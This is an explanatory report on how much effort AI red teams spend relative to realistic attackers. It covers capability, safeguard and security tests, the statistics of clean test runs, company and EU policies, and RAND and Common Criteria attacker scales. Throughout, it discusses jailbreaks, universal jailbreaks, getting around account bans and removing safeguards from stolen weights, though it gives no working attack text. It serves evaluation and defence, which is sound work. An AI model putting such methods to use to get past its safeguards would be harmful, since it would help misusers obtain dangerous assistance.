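# Matching the effort of AI red teams to the resources of realistic attackers

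## What a red team's result does and does not show

An AI red team tests a model by acting as an attacker or misuser would, searching for dangerous abilities and for ways around the model's protections. The team may consist of people or of automated programs. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind red-team their own models. Outside testers also red-team models, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable ones of their time). The results matter because companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when they make decisions about releasing models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). But every red team works within a budget, and the attackers it imitates may have less to spend, or far more.

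A red-team exercise starts from a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what they can spend. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares choosing a threat model to a bank deciding how to equip people it hires to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the vault, it provides personnel files instead. A team given the wrong tools may fail to open the vault, leaving the bank to believe it is safer than it is.

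### Terms

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes, and cap it with a token budget. A token is roughly a word or part of a word. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two ways of using test-time compute. An agent (a model that acts in steps, using tools) can make one long attempt, with room to explore and fix its mistakes, or several shorter attempts, any one of which might succeed.

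Scaffolding is the software around the model, such as the tools it can call and the code that passes results back to it. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, which changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Elicitation is getting a model to perform as well as it can, through scaffolding, fine-tuning or better prompts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test got from a model and what a user with more resources could get.

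Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harm, such as training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.

### Three kinds of test

The term "red-teaming" covers capability tests, safeguard tests and security tests, which people often confuse. Attackers get something different for their money in each.

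A capability test measures what the model can do without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the industry body's members, all large developers, lists using "low-refusal" models as good practice. A refusal can hide an ability that even a poorly funded attacker could reach through a jailbreak or some basic fine-tuning. An attacker with more money can buy tokens, better scaffolding, training runs and expert help, each of which can increase what the attacker gets out of the model.

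Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get forbidden help from a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could run one. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and paid red-teamers try to get the protected model to fulfil them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots hours spent against requests fulfilled, giving full credit only to answers as helpful as those of the unprotected model. Constant bans would keep the red team from looking for jailbreaks, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer then adds that time to the main team's hours.

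A red team's result measures how much effort an attack took, which can vary widely between models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Attackers with money can buy skilled labour, new accounts and, where a black market exists, jailbreaks that somebody else has already found.

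A security test of the developer measures how hard it is to steal the model's weights. It is a form of penetration testing, in which authorised experts simulate an attack on an organisation's computer systems. An attacker would spend money on intrusion specialists and infrastructure, or on bribing an insider. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that theft matters so much because whoever holds the weights can often remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. A model can therefore pass a demanding safeguard test and still offer little protection against an attacker rich enough to break in. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves model theft outside its scope, so a developer who followed it fully would still need a security test.

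Attackers do not need to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that developers of such models cannot restrict access or filter inputs and outputs. The important test for these models is what they can do once someone has removed their safeguards.

### Finding and not finding

If a red team gets a model to fulfil a forbidden request and can reproduce the result, the model has a weakness. If the team fails, the model may not have that weakness, or the team may have stopped too soon. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

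Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how likely a test is to miss a rare fault. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts all get harmless answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, that chance is 59%. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring it below 5%. If all 520 answers are harmless, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Real test sets provide somewhat weaker evidence than this because many of their prompts come from the same few templates, and near-copies add little information.

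A clean run can be strong evidence against a common fault. Kaur tests whether a model has a given harm rate or half that rate using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. A ratio of 1 means no evidence either way. When the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 520 prompts has a ratio of 0.77, which is weak evidence, and a run with one harmful answer has a ratio of 1.54. When the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean run's ratio falls to about 0.07. Even a run with exactly one harmful answer then favours the lower rate, since the higher one would have produced about five. A harmful answer therefore shows that a weakness exists, and a clean run cannot rule one out, but both results are evidence about how common the weakness is. For the gravest kinds of misuse, whether a weakness exists usually matters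 more than how common it is, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak that works.

Human red-teamers adapt each attempt to the last, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failure of that campaign provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts do at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But the 90% is hard to know. Kaur proposes estimating it with a positive control, which means running the same campaign against a model known to have the weakness and recording how often it succeeds. Kaur finds that developers routinely build suitable models, but almost none report the rate.

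All of these calculations describe the procedure the testers ran. A hundred failed campaigns of ten hours each are good evidence that ten-hour campaigns rarely succeed. They put no upper limit on the success rate of a thousand-hour campaign, because that is a different procedure. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) draws the same conclusion about capability tests, treating a developer's result as a lower bound that an outsider with better tools or more compute can exceed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and treats a capability claim that doesn't describe how the model was elicited as a claim about a test configuration only.

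Some published results come with clear limits on what they show. AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. It specified that the estimate applied to tasks similar to those in its suite, using its own testing setup and 2.5 million tokens per task. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, AISI wrote that the result did not necessarily show the model to be bad at such attacks, since it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the exercise. Performance on AISI's simulated networks was also still rising at the cap of 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the exercise. Because the model had changed, that does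 not settle whether the earlier version failed only because it ran out of tokens.

A successful jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed, but a separate comparison is needed to tell whether the attacker gained any uplift, meaning how much more they achieve with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red teams tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears and seldom check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

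### The effort curve

An effort curve plots success against the resources spent. The invented figures below show how many of 100 tasks two models solve at three token budgets.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 20 |
| 10 million | 24 | 38 |
| 100 million | 25 | 57 |

An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would report that the two models are equally capable, but an attacker who could pay for 100 million would get more than twice as much from model B as from model A. Model B might, for instance, be better at noticing and repairing its own errors, which helps little when the budget runs out early.

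AISI calls this a capability curve and treats a score taken while the curve is still rising as a lower bound. Evaluators have measured such curves for many models. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends matter, because the high-budget end bears on what well-resourced actors could achieve and the low-budget end on what people with little money could do. They also caution that a plateau may result from a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, rather than from more compute no longer helping.

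Clymer and colleagues apply the same idea to safeguards by plotting fulfilled requests against hours. These curves may not be smooth. A red-teamer might make no progress for weeks, then find a universal jailbreak and fulfil every request in the set. A long flat stretch at the start is therefore poor evidence about the rest of the curve.

### Too little effort and too much

A red team that uses fewer resources than the attackers it represents gives false assurance. The developer may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs, and no one can recall the weights once they are public.

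A red team that makes far more effort than any real attacker would can also do harm. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a novice, whom they define as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Suppose a developer tested whether this novice could succeed by giving ten specialists a year and the source code. The specialists would very probably find something, but their success would be almost no evidence of what the novice could do. The developer might then hold back a useful model or add restrictions that get in the way of legitimate work, a risk that Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf".

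It also wastes testers, who are scarce. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that working with outside experts takes a lot of time and money, and they doubt that organisations with fewer resources can do it at scale. The Frontier Model Forum considers the fullest simulations of an attack too demanding to repeat for every model.

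The Forum considers elicitation sufficient when it matches what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who match or exceed the assumed attacker. Such a margin is reasonable because releasing an unsafe model and needlessly delaying a safe one are seldom equally harmful. Kaur expresses the difference as a ratio *L*, the harm from the first mistake divided by the harm from the second. The developer should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to *L*. If *L* is 100 and the starting odds are even, a red-team run that finds no harmful output has to lower those odds a hundredfold. In Kaur's comparison of a given harm rate with half that rate, this takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1 in 100, about 9,200 when it is 1 in 1,000 and about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.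 The formula requires numbers for the starting odds and for *L*, and a developer and its critics may well disagree about both.

### Compute, time, expertise and access

Attackers and testers both draw on compute, time, expertise and access. Access can range from a public chat window to source code, model weights or a version of the model without safeguards. Testers often have privileged access, meaning access that outside attackers normally lack.

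Compute can replace some expertise. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. This substitution works best when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Someone also has to recognise when a dangerous answer is correct, and Ahmad and colleagues expect this to take more knowledge as models improve.

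Greater access to a model can make up for a red team's limited time. Testers who have a low-refusal version don't need to search for a jailbreak, so a small team can stand in for a more patient attacker. This works only for capability tests, because testing a version without safeguards doesn't show how well the released product resists misuse. More time often can't make up for limited access. For example, an attacker can't get the model's weights by typing prompts into a chat window, no matter how many they try.

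Time is the hardest of the four resources for a tester to match. After a release, users share prompts and build new tools, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later. A developer can hire more people to search in parallel before release, but they won't have techniques that are invented afterward, so the Forum suggests adding a margin for future improvements or treating a result as valid for a limited period.

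## How much effort laws, guidance and company policies ask for

Developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers their red teams should match and how much those attackers can spend. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, draft guidance from the US government and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link the effort of testing to some kind of attacker. None sets a token budget or a number of staff for model evaluations. Only the EU code suggests how long testing should take, giving at least 20 business days as an example.

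### Legal force and current versions

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on one way to meet them. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter contains the rules for testers, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts a copy of the chapter online. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. CSET called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

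*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is a set of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, released as a second public draft in January 2025. The institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The three companies wrote their own policies and can amend them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations in California and the EU, but it wrote that the earlier document "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

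| Document | Attacker behind the tests | Does it cover states? | Figure for testing effort | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios | If a scenario involves one | 20 business days, as an example | External evaluators and the European Commission |
| NIST draft | Each attacker the developer identifies | Yes, as a possible separate profile | None | No official body |
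| Anthropic | Ranges from people with basic technical training to well-funded teams | Yes, in its industry-wide recommendations on automated research | None | Company leaders, with external review in some cases |
| OpenAI | The high end of expected attackers | Its main biological threshold concerns non-state attackers | None | An internal group, with outside testers where feasible |
| Google DeepMind | Low- to medium-resourced actors, for weapons such as biological ones | Mainly as possible thieves of the model | None | Internal governance, with outside experts as needed |

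### Choosing the attacker

Companies that sign the EU code must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to each risk scenario. The companies write the scenarios, so they have a large say in which attackers they must match. A scenario about a government weapons programme would call for far more effort than one about a lone amateur.

Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, even if they worry only about amateur attackers, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the rule doesn't set how long to run them, so a team could use the newest scaffolding and still stop after too few tokens.

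The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives more detail on what to do when testers can't match an attacker. It recommends that developers first write "threat profiles", which identify possible attackers and the steps each would need to complete. A criminal group and a nation state might use the same ability in different ways, so they can have separate profiles. Developers then compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. If the team falls short, they can give it more access to the model or split a complex task into easier parts. For capability tests, they should allow for any remaining gap when they interpret the results, though the recommendation doesn't include a way to calculate the size of that allowance.

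The institute accepts that developers may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, infrastructure or rare expertise. Some attacks would also be too dangerous or unethical to carry out in full, so a red team may have to attempt a substitute task. The institute recommends choosing a substitute that is at least as easy as causing the real harm. If the red team failed at a harder task, that would be only weak evidence that an attacker couldn't cause the real harm.

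For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned about people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new ones, it describes a "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Its most demanding standard applies to AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Developers of such AI should make a strong case that it would not make any user significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even one backed by a top-tier state. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but writes that it cannot commit to following it alone.

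One of Anthropic's goals at that level is for its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. This goal is useful because it compares what the two groups find, regardless of how many hours they work. But it can't show how the internal team compares with a state, which could spend far more than the bounty participants.

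Anthropic's treatment of states has changed over time. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. For less capable models, its standard for preventing weight theft did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that such a model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That reason depends on testing thorough enough to find help that only a very capable attacker could extract.

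OpenAI wants its capability tests to "approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its most capable settings and the best scaffolding available at the time. They may also fine-tune the model if attackers are likely to be able to, for instance because OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find better techniques.

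For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns a novice who could create a known threat with the model's help. Its "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. A novice would seldom have the best scaffolding, so OpenAI's method can be more demanding than a test that imitates a typical novice. But a test without fine-tuning doesn't cover an attacker who steals the weights. OpenAI relies on separate security controls to prevent such theft.

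Google DeepMind acknowledges that other groups may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into testing for them, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It also sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Google DeepMind makes an exception for abilities in AI research. As a frontier developer, it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence. This reasoning doesn't apply to biological weapons or cyberattacks, because the developer isn't trying to do what the attacker would do.

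The company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns "low to medium resourced actors". The company considers these actors unlikely to steal model weights as effectively as a group at OC3, the middle level of RAND's scale of attackers. It does not specify an attacker in its cyber threshold. It recognises that a well-resourced state might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but thinks the highest levels of security are unnecessary, given automated defences and the harm such security would do to innovation. The security measures it recommends may still include red-teaming that imitates well-resourced hackers. A developer can therefore test its ordinary computer security against a stronger attacker than the one it uses to judge a model's abilities.

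### Days, staff and compute

Evaluators may need to design or adapt tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results within the EU code's 20 business days. If preparation and analysis took 12 days, eight would remain for attacking the model. The code describes 20 days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, but evaluators may need longer for a new method.

The provisions on people concern their qualifications, which can be shown by, for example, a relevant PhD, three years of directly relevant work or a widely used evaluation method that the person designed. Each team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the relevant danger. Compute budgets must be "adequate", with room for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Developers must also provide engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that could make a model appear less capable than it is. The full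 requirements don't apply to the lighter tests that developers run during a model's development.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer, so that the next round of tests would come before a model reached a dangerous level. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. It explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer.

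An auditor could check whether a company spent 1% of its compute on red teaming, but that amount depends on the model's cost and isn't directly tied to what an attacker can spend. If 1% came to $2 million, the test might far exceed a novice's resources and still fall short of a state's. Matching the test to the attacker fixes this, but someone has to estimate the attacker's effort, and two reasonable people could produce very different estimates.

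A numerical budget also doesn't ensure that testers use it well. Anthropic (2026) reported that some evaluations in the first year of its policy had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged that there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. One round of tests had also finished three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation. Anthropic then extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

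Anthropic also wrote in version 2.2 of the policy that it gave no number of red-teaming hours for safeguards because a pass mark would depend on other factors, including how well the company monitored use and how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. For example, two models might each withstand 100 hours of attack before someone finds a jailbreak. If one developer detects and blocks it within an hour and the other takes a month, attackers have much more time to cause harm with the second model. A rule based only on the 100 hours would treat both models the same. This is a good reason not to use one number for every model, but a developer could still state the number it chose and explain why.

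### Who checks the effort

The EU code provides the strongest outside check. Signatories must let qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. If they searched early and found no qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, they can proceed without them but must account for the added uncertainty. Outside evaluators should receive adequate access, information, time and resources, under the same provisions as the company's own teams.

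The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers include requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. Officials will need considerable expertise to judge whether a test matched a capable attacker. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

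Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its Risk Reports, which cover the company's evaluations and safeguards. External review is mandatory when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. It also commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year, which does not assess whether the results were sound.

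OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company arranges outside testing when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company involves external experts as needed. Under all three company policies, the organisation that wants to release the model usually also decides whether its testers tried hard enough.

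### Three standards, three budgets

The documents differ on how strong a red team should be. The EU code's minimum is to match the relevant attacker. OpenAI aims for the high end of the attackers it expects. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation for automated research comes closest to assuming the worst case, because it covers users backed by top-tier states.

The choice can change the result for the same model. Suppose tokens cost $5 per million and the developer has decided that model B, from the earlier example, would need stronger safeguards if it solved 50 of its 100 tasks. A typical criminal group could spend $50 on each task, and the best-funded group the developer expects could spend $500. A state would have no practical spending limit. The model and figures are invented.

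| Standard | Tokens per task | Cost of the test | Tasks solved | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the realistic attacker | 10 million | $5,000 | 38 | No |
| Match the high end | 100 million | $50,000 | 57 | Yes |
| Assume the worst case | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | At least 57 | Yes |

If the threshold were 60 tasks, the test at 100 million tokens would no longer trigger stronger safeguards. But the model's score was still rising when the test stopped, so a developer assuming the worst case couldn't rule out the need for them. It would have to keep testing with more tokens until the score levelled off, or treat the model as dangerous. Under a similar rule in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company would act as though a model had exceeded a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it.

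A red team that matches one realistic attacker keeps its effort in proportion to the danger, but it can understate the risk when there are many attackers. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a jailbreak. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, yet a red team that perfectly imitated one of them would almost certainly fail to find one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends considering both how many malicious actors may exist and what each can do.

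Testing at the high end partly protects against this problem and against a poor estimate of the typical attacker's budget, but the developer still has to judge which attackers to expect. Assuming the worst case makes that judgement less important, though it may lead the developer to restrict models that few real attackers could misuse. This assumption makes most sense where one successful attack could cause irreversible harm on a very large scale.

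### What testers disclose

Some published results include enough detail to compare the testing effort with an attacker's budget. For example, AISI published the token caps for its cyber tasks and simulated networks, so readers can judge whether a particular attacker could afford more tokens.

Developers' own reports can be less exact. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed with the EU code's elicitation requirements. It found that Anthropic had reported adapting test-time compute for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including by using flexible token limits in cyber evaluations. Some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Both practices help avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. To compare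 the cyber tests with an attacker's budget, however, a reader would also need to know how many tokens the model could use.

The broadest evidence on red-teaming practice comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 38 exercises with human red-teamers and 190 works on automated methods. Participants ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals and security specialists. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some automated methods stopped after a fixed number of queries, while others continued until they met a convergence criterion.

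The EU code's 20 business days are about twice the longest period in that review. The comparison is rough because the EU figure includes preparation and analysis, and many exercises in the review were never meant to support a decision about releasing a frontier model. Duration is also a poor measure of effort without the size of the team. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours for one person and about 4,000 for a team of 50.

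Even with identical hours, two teams may not search equally effectively. Feffer and colleagues tested this by changing only the instructions given to an automated attacker. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and adapted each to three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, making 45 versions. For each version, the attacker produced 100 attacks against each of five open-weight models, or 22,500 in total.

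Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm very broadly or very specifically than when they were in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when instructions included examples and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. The pattern also appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target. All the attackers were automated, so human teams might respond differently to the same wording. Testers may still be able to find more weaknesses by rewriting their instructions, with little or no extra compute.

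For this reason, Feffer and colleagues want testers to publish their instructions along with their results. They found that some researchers release their full prompts, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends recording each red team's goal, membership, expertise, resources, access, time and performance. Developers can share these records with the public or only with selected parties. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, but the promise does not specify hours, team sizes or token budgets. Anthropic may remove information from its public Risk Reports to protect public safety, trade secrets or legal interests, though it notes each omission. Public safety is a strong reason to withhold the text of a working jailbreak but a weaker one to withhold how many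 people searched for one and for how long, because those figures reveal very little about how the attack works.

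## How security practice describes attackers and sizes tests to them

Under company policies and official guidance, AI testers are supposed to match a realistic attacker, but they mostly have to work out for themselves what that attacker could do. Computer security, banking supervision and nuclear regulation have faced the same problem for decades. Some of their methods describe an attacker's resources. Others score how hard an attack was after it has happened, or have testers copy the behaviour of particular attacker groups.

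### Five levels of attacker

When Google DeepMind refers to a group at OC3, it is using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) on how developers could protect their models from theft. OC stands for operational capacity. The levels describe single operations rather than whole organisations, so one intelligence agency could run many operations at OC4 and a few at OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) repeats the definitions and applies them to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI models.

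| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access to the target organisation |
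| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure for outsiders; access to sensitive resources for insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
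| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Attackers vary in funding, skill, numbers, infrastructure and prior access, and RAND combined all of these into one scale to allow rough comparisons. Each level includes the abilities of those below it. Real attackers don't always fit a single level. The novice described by Clymer and colleagues has less skill than an OC1 attacker but up to $30,000, which could be three times the budget at OC2. Rounding up to OC3 would treat the novice as ten experienced professionals, while rounding down to OC1 would remove nearly all the money.

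OC3 has a similar problem because it includes both criminal groups and insiders. A disgruntled researcher might have very little money but already have access to the company's systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. This makes sense for a company planning its security spending, but a red team would need two exercises, one simulating ten outsiders and the other simulating someone with a staff account.

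The scale also has no measure of compute. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, $1,000 would buy 200 million tokens and $1 million would buy 200 billion. AISI capped its simulated attacks at 100 million tokens, which would cost $500, so an amateur at OC1 could afford two such attempts. A developer could therefore match the token budgets of the lower levels quite cheaply, but would find it harder to match ten experienced people working for several months.

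More hours can't always make up for a lower level of operational capacity (OC). The experts RAND consulted judged eight of 38 ways of stealing model weights to be probably infeasible at OC1 to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. They also disagreed more about the top two levels than about the other three, so the evidence for specifying a test for a state attacker is less reliable.

Strong attackers can still use simple methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who said that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed login details or badly configured systems, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. A red team imitating a state should therefore try simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

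### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

The Common Criteria (2022) are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Evaluators test a product against an attacker whose assumed "attack potential" is Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. This level determines how thoroughly they search for weaknesses. In the least demanding test, they look for known weaknesses in public information. For an Enhanced-Basic attacker, they also read conference papers and theses, and investigate any parts of the design that worried them during the rest of the evaluation. For Moderate and High attackers, they examine all the design evidence using a method planned in advance.

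A product fails if evaluators find a weakness that an attacker at or below the assumed level could exploit. Evaluators don't have to search for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, and if they find one, they report it but the product can still pass. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, points out that evaluators typically won't recognise a weakness that takes a very high attack potential to exploit. A pass at the Basic level is therefore very little evidence that a product would resist attackers with High attack potential.

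If evaluators are unsure whether an attack falls within the assumed level, they score it on five factors: the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the target, their window of opportunity and their equipment. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists the lowest and highest scores for each. GlobalPlatform is an industry body that develops standards for secure chips and devices, and O'Donoghue chairs its group of attack experts.

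The same method can score an attack on an AI model's safeguards. In the first of three hypothetical cases, experts from several fields spend seven months finding a universal jailbreak, using ordinary laptops and public information. The service puts no practical limit on their attempts. In the second, the team also uses closely guarded source code that the developer provides. In the third, someone with no expertise copies the jailbreak from a website the day after it is published.

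| Factor | Lowest and highest scores | Experts find the jailbreak | Experts find it with source code | A layman copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
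| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (multiple bespoke) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | 38 | 1 |

Under the general scoring tables, an attack that scores 25 or more is beyond even a High attacker, and one that scores less than 10 is within reach of a Basic attacker. If this were the model's only weakness, the model would pass the most demanding test the day before the attack was published and fail the easiest one the day after, even though the model had not changed. Account bans could narrow the window of opportunity and add as many as ten points to the score, but copying the attack would still score far less than discovering it.

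The extra 11 points for source code reflect that an outsider would have to obtain the code first. Without them, a reader might assume that anyone with seven months and the right expertise could repeat the experts' success.

Smartcard evaluators deal with publication by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) calls the distinction essential for documenting an attack, but evaluators still add the two scores together. Under O'Donoghue's figures for smartcards, finding the jailbreak from public information would score 14 (six for time, seven for expertise and one for standard equipment). Repeating it within a day would score five (three for time and two for equipment).

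Under the smartcard tables, the total of 19 would mean that the product resists only Basic attackers, whereas the general tables put the same discovery beyond a High attacker. They differ mainly because the smartcard tables give at most six points for time spent on discovery, while the general ones give up to 19. The choice of table can therefore decide whether a product passes. The Common Criteria say that their values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. AI evaluators would need to develop their own values, ideally from records of many real attacks.

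The scores are also too coarse to distinguish many jailbreaks. In O'Donoghue's summary, anything that takes less than a week gets the lowest score for time. The 40-fold difference that AISI found between two models might therefore not affect the score. If an expert took ten minutes to jailbreak one model, 40 times as long would still be less than seven hours.

Attacks with several stages are also hard to score. O'Donoghue describes an attack on a secure area of a phone's processor that exploited four separate weaknesses. Finding any one of them would score only six to eight points on the smartcard scale. Scoring them separately makes the whole attack look easy, but adding the scores gives 24 to 32 points and counts the same expert four times. Evaluators would face the same problem with an attacker who had to get past a model's refusal training and two classifiers.

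For these reasons, AI testers may find the five factors more useful than the total. The Common Criteria already let developers specify the factors individually, for example by assuming attackers are experts with specialised equipment. Such a profile could describe a novice with $30,000 much more accurately than an OC level can. It would need an extra entry for compute, which is expensive in large amounts but available to anyone who can pay.

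The reporting rules would carry over more easily. Evaluators must outline their approach, the configurations they tested, and the depth and results of their testing. They must also document each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it.

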